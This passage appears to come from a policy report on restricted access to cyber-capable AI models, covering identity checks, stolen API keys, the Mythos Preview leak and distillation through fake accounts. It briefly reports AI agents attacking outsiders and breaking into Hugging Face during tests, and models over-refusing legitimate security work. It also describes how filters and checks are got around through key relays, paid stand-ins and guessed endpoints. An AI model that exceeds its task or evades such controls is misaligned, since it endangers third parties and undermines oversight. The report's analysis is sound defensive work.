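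Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start, but it admitted only a small group, through Glasswing. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Glasswing gave those responsible for critical software time to repair it before similar models reached malicious actors. One repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update, so a small group can help many people. Anthropic also doubted that it could prevent misuse in a wider release. While expanding Glasswing, it acknowledged that it lacked strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, every other developer did too.

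Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. The companies rated more than 33,000 of these flaws critical or high. But these are counts of flaws found, and a head start helps only if someone repairs the software before an attacker finds the same flaw. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

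Choosing a small group also gives the AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with access may find flaws that its competitors can't. The AI companies profit from selling restricted models, so their commercial interests could influence who gets access.

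O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's newest model. Large companies can pass the checks, but they depend on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget. The maintainers of those projects receive the results of other people's automated searches without having the same tools. To help, Anthropic offers projects free scans and has set aside $35 million in model credits for open-source security, while OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers deal with the flaws that AI tools find. The AI companies still decide which tools a maintainer gets, though these offers may suit a volunteer who has no time to run a model.

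In practice, the two approaches have become more similar. Anthropic now admits individuals after a fairly simple check. OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber models for organisations, and one of its criteria is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". To apply that criterion, OpenAI has to judge who matters, which it had said it wanted to avoid.

Anthropic can also serve people without deciding whether to trust them with the model. In August, it argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. It therefore built Mythos 5 into its code scanner, Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs but gives the user no way to ask for an exploit. Partners are building similar products. An attacker could still make use of the list of flaws if they got the scanner to examine someone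 else's code.

How widely defenders should get access to a model depends on how far it is ahead of what attackers already have. If attackers could soon do the same with an open model, keeping defenders out mostly helps the attackers. If the model is far ahead, limiting access to a small group can help, provided the group uses the time to repair the most important software first.

### What restrictions cost defenders

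These restrictions hindered Hugging Face in July, when commercial models refused to help analyse the break-in and it had to use an open model instead. OpenAI's agents, which carried out the break-in, had been running without production classifiers, so the safeguards did not obstruct them.

Such refusals are hard to avoid because the records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and malicious files, so a classifier that looks for dangerous material will find plenty of it even in an honest investigation. Trusted access can help, but only if the victim already has it. The agents went from their first malicious upload to administrator-level access in less than a day, while even Anthropic's fastest review has a target of two days. A company that might need trusted access should apply before an emergency and keep an open model ready in case the restricted model still refuses requests from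 its approved account.

False alarms also interrupt routine work. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes how Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer in September and the older Opus 4.8 took over. He was not planning anything offensive, and had run into the same block several times while tracing an ordinary software crash. This may be because Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

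Van de Meer nevertheless supports the restriction and says he would have worried more without it. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a less sympathetic account by someone familiar with red-team work, in which security staff act as attackers. Claude Code blocked the writer's research in April, soon after Anthropic introduced new guardrails. The writer argues that AI agents greatly speed up red-team work, so a refusal puts a red team at a disadvantage.

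These are individual complaints, and there is little good data on how often safeguards block legitimate security work. The Hacker News reports that Fable 5's classifiers leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected, but that figure covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. OpenAI's 1.5% completion rate is skewed the other way, because the company chose requests that it would not want most users to make. A useful measure would count how many requests from real security workers the safeguards wrongly refused.

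When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work to an older model. This disrupts users less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer, though from a weaker model.

Both companies have since responded to complaints. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests from researchers who had passed OpenAI's strictest checks. The increase from 57.3% to 95.0% suggests that the new training largely solved this problem for Red customers. Individuals can't apply for Red, so the training didn't help them. Anthropic opened Mythos to individuals in October, but it warns members of every tier that work their tier allows may still be blocked.

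### Do identity and purpose predict use?

An identity check can establish who an applicant is, but not what they will do. Its main value is probably deterrence, because an identified person who misuses a model risks losing access, their career and perhaps their freedom. This should discourage most people with a reputation to protect, but it will have little effect on someone who works for a hostile government or uses another person's identity.

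A stated purpose is weaker evidence, since a criminal can describe defensive work as convincingly as a defender can. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a tool that gets past the protection on a Mac's stored passwords and reads the browser's login data. Either a security tester or a thief could use such a tool. OpenAI compared four combinations of model and access, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access complied. In that case, OpenAI has to rely on its earlier decision to approve the customer.

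Past conduct is a better guide because it is harder to fake. Someone who has reported flaws responsibly for years has had many chances to misuse them. Anthropic requires this kind of evidence for Red Team Access. Its basic requirements for Defense Access are only proof of identity, a description of the work and acceptance of the terms, although links to public work can speed up the review. This sensibly matches the checks to the risk, but it disadvantages newcomers, who may be honest and skilled without having a record yet.

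The risk also grows with the number of applicants. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and one in 1,000, or 100 people, intends harm. A check that stops 90% of them still gives ten people a model that can help with real attacks. Limiting access to a smaller group reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations used all 25 places that the Specialized tier allows, about 5,000 people would have access. Anthropic vets each organisation, then relies largely on the organisation's own background checks to ensure that the staff it chooses are suitable.

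Even honest users with a legitimate purpose can't guarantee that a model will act safely. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI would all have passed any reasonable check, but models they were running attacked outsiders during legitimate safety tests in 2026. Trusted access guards against users with bad intentions, but not against an agent that goes beyond its task. It may increase that danger by removing refusals that would have stopped the agent.

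OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards create risks from misaligned models as well as from malicious users. In August, it urged Daybreak customers to use Auto-review, its automatic check on risky agent actions, and to run security work in a sandbox without open internet access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained its newest cyber model to stay within the limits researchers set.

Known security companies can also disagree with a provider about what they were allowed to do. Anthropic knew that Cathedral was looking for flaws under its disclosure programme, yet it accuses the company of breaking the rules, which Cathedral disputes. Checking Cathedral's identity and purpose would not have prevented the dispute, but Anthropic at least knew whom to hold responsible, which it might not have known after an anonymous intrusion.

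The companies could test their assumption with data that only they have. They could compare misuse rates among approved users and similar users who didn't apply, and check whether applicants with stronger evidence caused fewer problems. They could also publish how many approvals they have withdrawn and why. Counts of vulnerabilities found measure the benefits of access, but can't be used to tell whether the right people received it.

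## What does an identity check prove, and how does it fail?

Passing an identity check is good evidence that a person matching the photo on a seemingly genuine document was in front of the camera. It doesn't show what they intend to do with the model, whether they work where they say they do, or who will use the account later. An attacker can try to pass with a fake or pay a real person to take the check, and better detection of fakes would not prevent the second method.

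### From document to decision

OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of individuals who want a model with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic also checks some ordinary users. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, carries out the checks, which usually take less than five minutes.

The applicant first photographs a document. Anthropic accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital licences, which makes it harder to use a stolen image of someone else's card.

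Software then looks for signs of forgery by comparing the document's layout and security features with those of genuine documents of the same type, and by checking whether the printed details agree. Some services also check with the issuing authority, or another trusted source, whether the details belong to a real person.

Next, the applicant may have to take a live selfie. Liveness detection software checks for signs that the camera is seeing a person and not a photo, a mask or a screen. Another program compares the selfie with the photo on the document and scores how similar the faces are. If the score is above a set threshold, the program treats the two faces as the same person. A lower threshold lets in more strangers who look like the document's owner, while a higher one turns away more real owners who have aged or have a poor photo.

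Finally, the service combines these results with other signals, such as a face that has appeared under another name or a connection from an unexpected country, to produce a risk score. The provider then accepts the applicant, refuses them or asks a member of staff to decide. A person with a genuine document and a matching face can still lose access because of something else about the account.

None of these steps shows who employs the applicant. A provider that wants to know this needs separate evidence. Anthropic now verifies some businesses as well as individuals.

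### How strong is a remote check?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three levels of identity assurance in its current Digital Identity Guidelines, published in 2025.

| Level | What it requires | What it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some evidence of identity, with details that match a reliable source | Mass sign-ups and invented identities |
| 2 | Stronger evidence and a more rigorous link to the applicant, for which a face match is one option | Basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
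| 3 | A session on site with a trained member of staff, who also records a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint | Skilled forgery and deception, and later denials by the applicant |

A document and selfie check on a phone is closest to level 2, but it only reaches that level if it meets all the other requirements, including comparing the applicant's details with a reliable source. An applicant can't reach level 3 from home. Even level 3 doesn't establish the applicant's purpose, although trained staff might notice that someone else is coaching the applicant.

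For face matching, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and at most one false rejection in 100 comparisons of the same person. These limits cover only the matching step, so the full identity check can fail much more often.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) independently tested five commercial remote identity checks on 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected 10.5% of participants, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, and treated demographic groups about equally. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

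In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs that look for fake faces in ordinary images and video. Some were good at detecting two or three types of fake, but none detected every type. Both the fakes and the detectors have improved since then, so the exact results are out of date. But a vendor's success against one kind of fake is still weak evidence that its product will detect another.

### Forged documents and faked faces

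A forger may alter a genuine document, copy one, or create one for a synthetic identity, which mixes real and invented details to describe a person who doesn't exist. Checking the details with the issuing authority can expose an invented person. This check is less useful when a forgery carries a real person's details, and the provider then has to rely on the document's appearance and the face match.

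AI image generators have made forgery easier to attempt, but not necessarily to do well. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the trade in Claude accounts, describes Chinese-language forum discussions about services that generate fake documents. Forum users complain about the quality of the images. They also warn that the operators may be collecting customers' photos, which could expose those customers to identity theft.

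An attacker can fake a face in two main ways. They can show the camera an imitation, such as a printed photo or a mask, or replace the camera's feed with a recorded or generated video. Liveness detection deals mainly with imitations. To guard against replaced video, the provider also needs assurance that the video came from a real camera on the applicant's device.

Antipov reports that in the first half of 2026, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected for signs of fraud, across companies in many industries. In 86.2% of cases, someone showed the camera a false image or other imitation, and 76.5% of the attempts did not use AI-generated images. These are Persona's own figures, and it sells protection against such fraud.

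The figures suggest that simple fakes are still more common than AI-generated ones, at least among the attempts Persona detects. They don't show how many fakes get through, because they count only rejected selfies. If AI-generated faces are harder to detect, their true share could be higher than the figures imply. One person who tries 50 times may also add 50 rejected selfies to the total.

A provider can change its first decision on an identity check. In September 2026, Persona introduced Escalated Verifications, a product that re-examines suspicious checks after the applicant has finished. This could catch a fake that passed at first, but Antipov notes that it is unknown whether Anthropic uses the product.

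### Real people who take the check for someone else

The simplest way to defeat a check that looks for fakes is to have a real person take it. A recruiter pays someone to present their own document and face, and then hands the account to a buyer. Because the document and face are genuine, the check correctly identifies the person in front of the camera.

In November 2026, reports emerged that people were selling Claude accounts in the names of Indonesian residents. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, so people there have a reason to buy an account that someone else has verified. Antipov summarises the two main sources of these reports.

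HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians. Sellers asked for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the subscription, and did not guarantee against a later ban. The advertisements are reasonable evidence that people were offering such accounts, but they don't show whether the accounts existed or worked, or how the sellers obtained the identities.

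The other is Tirto.id, an Indonesian news site, which described a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote. The man who wrote the post claimed to have travelled 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, paying villagers cash to verify their identity in person so that he could resell the accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that he sold any.

A similar story spread on X. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a post on an Indonesian blog, describes the claim that someone was running a "Claude KYC" business in villages in western Indonesia. KYC stands for "know your customer", the financial industry's term for identity checks. When the blogger wrote on 9 November, neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed it. The story may well be about the same man as the RedNote post, so it doesn't count as independent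 evidence.

Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) is a comparable report from Russia, where Claude is also unavailable. It describes middlemen who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get an account verified. They reportedly find citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and in other workplaces, and pay them a small fee to use their documents. The report relies entirely on one Telegram channel, Baza, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

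The method is well documented outside AI. 深圳新闻网's *警惕！个人实名账号出租出售竟暗藏洗钱犯罪陷阱* (2026), a Chinese police notice that a Shenzhen news site republished, describes a gang in Xinjiang that hired casual labourers for 150 to 180 yuan a day. The workers registered accounts in their own names and passed face scans for Alipay, a large payment service. The gang then used the accounts to launder money. Police seized more than 500 phones and 280 payment accounts and took criminal measures against 17 suspects.

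If recruiters can get past a payment company's face checks for about $25 a day, they can probably get past an AI company's too. The Indonesian and Russian reports concern ordinary subscriptions, and many of the buyers may only want a chatbot that isn't available in their country. But the same trick could work against a provider that relaxes its cyber safeguards mainly on the basis of identity, and a serious attacker could easily afford these prices.

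People who sell the use of their identities may not understand the risks. Bhyllabus l'énigme points out that the recruiter may control the email address, password and recovery number from the start, so the named person can't close the account later. If the buyer uses the account for a crime, the evidence points first to the person on the document. Someone might also use copies of the document and selfie to try to open accounts elsewhere.

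This makes an identity check a weaker deterrent. A villager who was paid once in cash has no influence over the buyer, and if the provider bans the account, the buyer loses little more than the purchase price.

Several measures could make the trade more expensive. A provider can limit how many accounts one face or document can open, so recruiters must keep finding new people. It can also ask for another selfie later, without warning, so the seller has to stay in touch with the person who took the first one. For access to the most dangerous capabilities, it can ask for evidence that a recruit is unlikely to have, such as a record of security work or confirmation from an employer. Chinese law also prohibits selling or renting internet accounts and helping others with real-name checks.

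None of these measures stops a malicious person who applies in their own name and can take another selfie whenever the provider asks.

### Honest people turned away

Some honest applicants fail because of a blurred photo, an expired document or a technical fault. Anthropic lets people try again within the same check and use a different document. Those who run out of attempts can ask the company for help. These errors are usually fairly easy to fix, provided the applicant has another suitable document.

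A problem is harder to fix when someone passes the check and then loses the account. In October 2026, holders of Russian passports complained that this had happened to them. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and banned him two days later, immediately after he uploaded his passport. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans.

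The cause of the bans is unclear. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its published policy restricts where people can use Claude but doesn't mention citizenship. One user in Georgia published a letter in which the company's security team cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" without naming any. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has verified the letter and that no independent evidence shows nationality alone led to the bans.

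The bans may have happened because Anthropic's system treats a Russian passport as a sign that the user is in Russia. The company lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. But a passport shows citizenship and is poor evidence of where someone lives. Meduza reports that some users with Chinese passports passed the check, which suggests that a passport from an unsupported country doesn't always lead to a ban. Some of the banned users may also have broken a rule that they didn't mention in their complaints.

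If the complaints are accurate, better document checks or face matching would not help, because the passports were genuine and the faces matched. The provider would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct result. A better remedy would be to tell users which rule they had supposedly broken and accept other evidence, such as a visa or proof of address. Anthropic has an appeal form, but Meduza cites an X post by a user who said an appeal had failed to restore his account.

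Identity checks can also prevent wrongful bans. VOI's *Claude Can Ask for Official Identity* reports that Anthropic introduced its verification policy partly so that users it suspects of fraud can appeal instead of losing their accounts at once. This gives honest users a way to clear their names, as long as the company doesn't treat their ID itself as a new reason for suspicion.

Wrongful bans may also help sellers of verified accounts. Life.ru links the Russian trade in these accounts to the wave of checks that began in October. An honest user who can't get an account in their own name may turn to the same sellers as a criminal, which makes it harder for the provider to tell the two apart.

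### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 500 of them are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Honest | 99,500 | 98,505 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 98,530 | 1,470 |

The check works well for the provider, since only about one in 3,900 of the people it admits is malicious. But it also turns away 995 honest people, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 199 to 1 and even a small error rate affects many of them. They make up about two-thirds of everyone the check rejects, so a provider shouldn't treat a failed check as proof of bad intent.

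These error rates are probably optimistic. If the check wrongly rejected 10.5% of honest people, like the product in the 2024 study, it would turn away about 10,450 of them. The 95% figure also assumes that attackers use something the check can detect. If 100 of the 500 attackers each paid a real person to take the check, and these recruits passed as often as honest applicants, 99 of those attackers would get in. So would 20 of the other 400, for a total of 119, almost five times as many as before.

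Attackers can also try again. If each made three independent attempts under different identities, about 71 of the 500 would succeed at least once. Letting someone start again with a new name and document is much more dangerous than letting an honest person retake a blurred photo, which carries little risk.

Appeals involve a similar trade-off. Suppose everyone who fails the check appeals, and the reviewers reinstate 80% of the honest people and 5% of the attackers. This restores access for 796 honest people but also admits about 24 more attackers, nearly doubling the number with access. Appeals may still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each attacker could do with the model.

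The provider can reduce the harm from both errors by changing what happens after a failed check. A security worker who is refused a less restricted model but keeps an ordinary account loses some useful help. A subscriber who loses the whole account may also lose access to current work, although the banned user who posted on X said he could still export his chats. A failed check is weak evidence against any one person, so it is usually fairer to withhold only the less restricted model, which still keeps the most dangerous capabilities from anyone the provider doubts.

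### What happens to the documents

Every applicant takes on a privacy risk, including honest people the check rejects. Persona holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data. Persona may use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within limits Anthropic sets.

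This arrangement keeps the images out of Anthropic's own systems, so an intruder there would not find them in storage. But it places the documents with a company that checks identities for many clients, which makes it an attractive target. Contracts and encryption reduce the risk, but they can't undo a leak, and people can't replace their faces as they can a stolen passport.

Other companies that handle identity documents have had serious leaks. Kolas (2026) describes two in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, an opinion article that criticises age-check laws. In one, hackers breached an outside supplier of the chat platform Discord and exposed about 70,000 government identity documents. The documents came from users who had submitted them to appeal after an automated system wrongly classed those users as possible minors.

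In the second, much larger case, a dark web service offered 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences in September 2026. Reports traced the scans to IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, which acknowledged that an outsider may have accessed or copied customer information from its cloud storage. IDScan.net mainly checks documents in shops and other physical places, so the case does not directly measure the risk in online checks. Neither leak is known to involve Persona.

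Leaks like these can also weaken later identity checks. A criminal with a real person's licence details can answer questions about that person or produce a more convincing forgery. This is a good reason to require the physical document and a live selfie, which are harder to get from a stolen database than names and numbers.

The most reliable protection is to store less data. A provider could keep only the result of the check, the date and a reference number, and have the vendor delete the images soon afterwards. But without the images, staff would find it harder to review an appeal, investigate a suspected stand-in or notice the same face under several names. A reasonable compromise is to delete the images of successful applicants quickly and keep those from disputed cases until the appeal ends.

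A newer method, the zero-knowledge proof, avoids giving the document to the provider. It lets a person prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. The European Union has built an age-check app on this principle. Kolas objects that someone still has to check an identity document when the user sets up the app, so the sensitive data still exists at that earlier step. A security consultant claimed to have broken into a public version of the app in less than two minutes.

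An age limit requires only one fact about the user, but trusted access to cyber-capable models depends on being able to hold a named person responsible. An anonymous proof could show that the applicant has passed a check somewhere, and perhaps that they have opened only one account. If that account were later used in an attack, the provider would need a way to learn the applicant's name, so some organisation would still have to keep a record of it.

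## How are accounts and keys stolen, shared and resold?

An identity check vets the person who opens an account, but someone else may use the account afterwards. Thieves collect access keys that customers have left exposed, authorized users share their access with others, and resellers sell access through thousands of false accounts. In each case, the provider sees a valid credential. Some account holders are paid to pass an identity check for a buyer, while others don't know that anyone else is using their account.

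### Why a key works for anyone who holds it

A program usually identifies itself to a model's provider with an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which offers OpenAI's models, the key is 52 random letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit over stolen keys. Such a key is too long to guess, but anyone who copies it can use it, because the server doesn't check who sent it.

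A provider can make a copied key useless by tying it to a device, a network address or a project, but many services don't do this by default. Most Azure services accept a key alone unless the customer changes the setting. Microsoft recommends that customers in production switch to a system that gives each user or program its own identity and role.

A developer may accidentally leak a key by writing it into a program and later publishing the code. Criminals run tools that search public code for exposed keys, and they can also steal keys by breaking into private systems. Microsoft advises customers to check code before publishing it, encrypt stored keys, keep track of who has them and replace them regularly.

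Someone who steals a key also gets any exceptions the provider has granted its owner. Azure normally filters harmful requests and stores prompts for up to 30 days so that staff can investigate abuse, but approved customers can loosen the filters or have the monitoring switched off. Microsoft doesn't allege that anyone stole a key with these exceptions, but exceptions like them make a vetted security company's key worth far more to an attacker than an ordinary subscriber's.

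### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. It found that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In December it sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court, which allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Two months later it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

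Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, and users made the images, many of which were sexual pictures of celebrities. Users often paid for one of several levels of service.

Users didn't need a key or much skill. Their requests went to a relay server, which attached a stolen key and forwarded them to Azure, so they appeared to come from the paying customer. Azure was supposed to deliver results only to an address the customer had chosen, but Microsoft says the group's software bypassed this restriction. Tying a key to an address therefore helps only if the person holding the key can't change the address.

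Microsoft doesn't know how the group obtained all of the keys. It says members used credentials "scraped from public sources", and that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in stolen data. No court had tested these allegations when Microsoft filed them.

The size of the losses is also unclear. Microsoft says its investigation and repairs cost well over $5,000, the minimum loss for its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the stolen services were also worth more than $5,000. It gives no total and doesn't say whether the customers had to pay for the thieves' use. An email to its lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users and a theft "potentially" worth millions. This is weak evidence, since several such emails came from suspected members who were trying to blame one another.

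The case involved images, but a relay can pass on a request for an exploit just as easily. Some versions also worked with other companies' models, and one used apparently stolen Google keys. Three of the alleged users don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so some people may just have wanted cheap or anonymous access.

After Microsoft seized the website, members of the group began accusing each other in their own channels. The lawsuit clearly disrupted this group, but it didn't end the trade. In late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still named illegal resellers of model access as one reason that AI-assisted attacks had become cheaper.

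### Mythos Preview on its launch day

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to organisations it had chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but the explanation of how the group got in depends mainly on that person's word.

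Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how the users gained access. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. One member had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use some of them and the related software. The group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A recent data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train AI, had revealed details of that format.

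The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The group gave Mythos tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

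Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, but the investigation was at an early stage and the company may not have had time to find any. The statement didn't cover the guessed address, the claim about other models or whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked.

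The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* focuses on the guessed address, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the contractor's credentials. These explanations can both be true if the group guessed where to find the model and used the contractor's credentials to get in.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the most important missing control was a separate permission for each model. The system should have checked whether this contractor was allowed to use Mythos and refused the request, even though it came to the right address with a valid credential. The vendor may also have had permission to test Mythos, and the contractor may have shared that access. In that case, a credential tied to the contractor's work computer would have made sharing harder.

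Anthropic could also have monitored the vendor more closely. On launch day only about 50 organisations were supposed to have the model, so the company could have checked each account using it against a short list. None of these measures requires new technology. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) includes a comment calling the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

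David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably reach the model. A rough calculation supports his view. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. He did not count contractors who test models for Anthropic, and Bloomberg's account suggests that the leak came from one of them.

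Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he gave was how easily the forum got in. There are no reports that the group attacked anyone, but one with worse intentions could have used the same access to look for flaws in other people's software.

### Networks of false accounts

Some resellers open accounts instead of stealing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They did this for distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but Anthropic's terms forbid others from distilling Claude.

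| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

Because Claude isn't available in China, the companies bought access from proxy services. These services spread their customers' requests over many accounts, some opened directly with Anthropic and others through cloud companies. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000, so the two figures may overlap.

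The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach. Banning accounts one at a time also does little, because the service replaces each one. Even without replacements, a provider that closed 100 accounts a day would need 200 days to shut down a network of 20,000 accounts.

Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Still, it is in a good position to count accounts on its own service.

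The campaigns were meant to copy Claude, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used these accounts for hacking. But the same networks could help an attacker. A reseller's customer avoids the identity check and can switch to another account if the provider bans one. An attacker could also divide a job among many accounts so that none of them shows the whole plan.

Anthropic also found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by abusing educational accounts and its programmes for security researchers and start-ups. This is a particular concern for trusted access, because a fraudulent account in a security programme could have weaker cyber safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the accounts did. It has since tightened its checks on all three routes.

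Training another model on Claude's answers creates a longer-lasting danger. Anthropic argues that such a copy is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. If the developer releases the copy openly, an attacker can run it without an account. It is hard to say how much of the copy's cyber skill comes from Claude, since the developer also trains it in other ways.

### What OpenAI requires of approved individuals

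OpenAI has some of the most detailed public rules for protecting an approved account. Individuals who want Daybreak must have a paid plan, turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and register at least one hardware security key. People who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

A hardware security key is a small device that stores a secret and never transmits it. When the user signs in, the website sends the device a fresh challenge, and the device uses the secret to produce an answer that works only for that website and that login. A criminal who tricks the user into typing a password on a fake page therefore can't sign in.

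OpenAI accepts only certified devices whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it confirms the device's model by checking signed information from the device. A login key saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement, although the user may also have one as a second way to sign in.

Account recovery is often easier to attack than the login itself, because a thief can pretend to be a customer who has lost a password. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password or remove the protection. A user who has lost every way to sign in needs a recovery key saved in advance, and must then wait 48 hours. A user who also loses the key may lose the account permanently. These restrictions are probably reasonable for an account that can help write attacks.

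A user who switches off the setting or removes the last hardware key can lose approval. To get it back, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and pass another review. This prevents people from meeting the requirement to get approved and then dropping it. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and told them to reapply.

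These rules don't cover organisations, which go through a separate process. Advanced Account Security isn't available for company-managed accounts. Only organisations can use the strongest cyber models, so the protection of these models depends heavily on each customer's own login system.

OpenAI limits where an organisation's access works. A program gets the relaxed safeguards only if its API key belongs to a project where an organisation owner has turned on Daybreak. The organisation's default project can't qualify, and the person in charge of a project can't change the setting. A key leaked from any other project is therefore still subject to the standard safeguards. For people who sign in to Codex, a workspace administrator decides which roles may use Daybreak.

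A leaked key from the approved project is still dangerous, so OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief on another network can't use the key, but an attacker who has taken over an agent inside the customer's network can, because the agent's requests come from an approved address.

### Which controls would have helped

The table estimates how much each control would have helped in the three cases.

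| Control | Storm-2139's stolen keys | Mythos Preview | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Little, because an API key works without a login | Little, because the contractor could sign in anyway | Little, because the reseller controls the login |
| Short-lived, narrow keys | A lot, because exposed keys would soon expire | A lot, if the contractor's key had covered only approved models | Little, because the reseller can request new keys |
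| Access tied to a workspace or network | A lot, because the relay was outside the customers' networks | Some, because other members would have had to go through the contractor | Little, because the reseller uses its own network |
| Spending limits | Some, because they cap what a thief can use | Little, because simple websites cost little to build | Little, because the work is spread over many accounts |
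| Prompt removal of leavers | Unclear, because nobody has explained how all the keys leaked | None, because the contractor was still employed | None |
| Audits of vendors | Little, because the keys belonged to customers | A lot, if an audit had found the excessive access | Some, for accounts opened through cloud companies |

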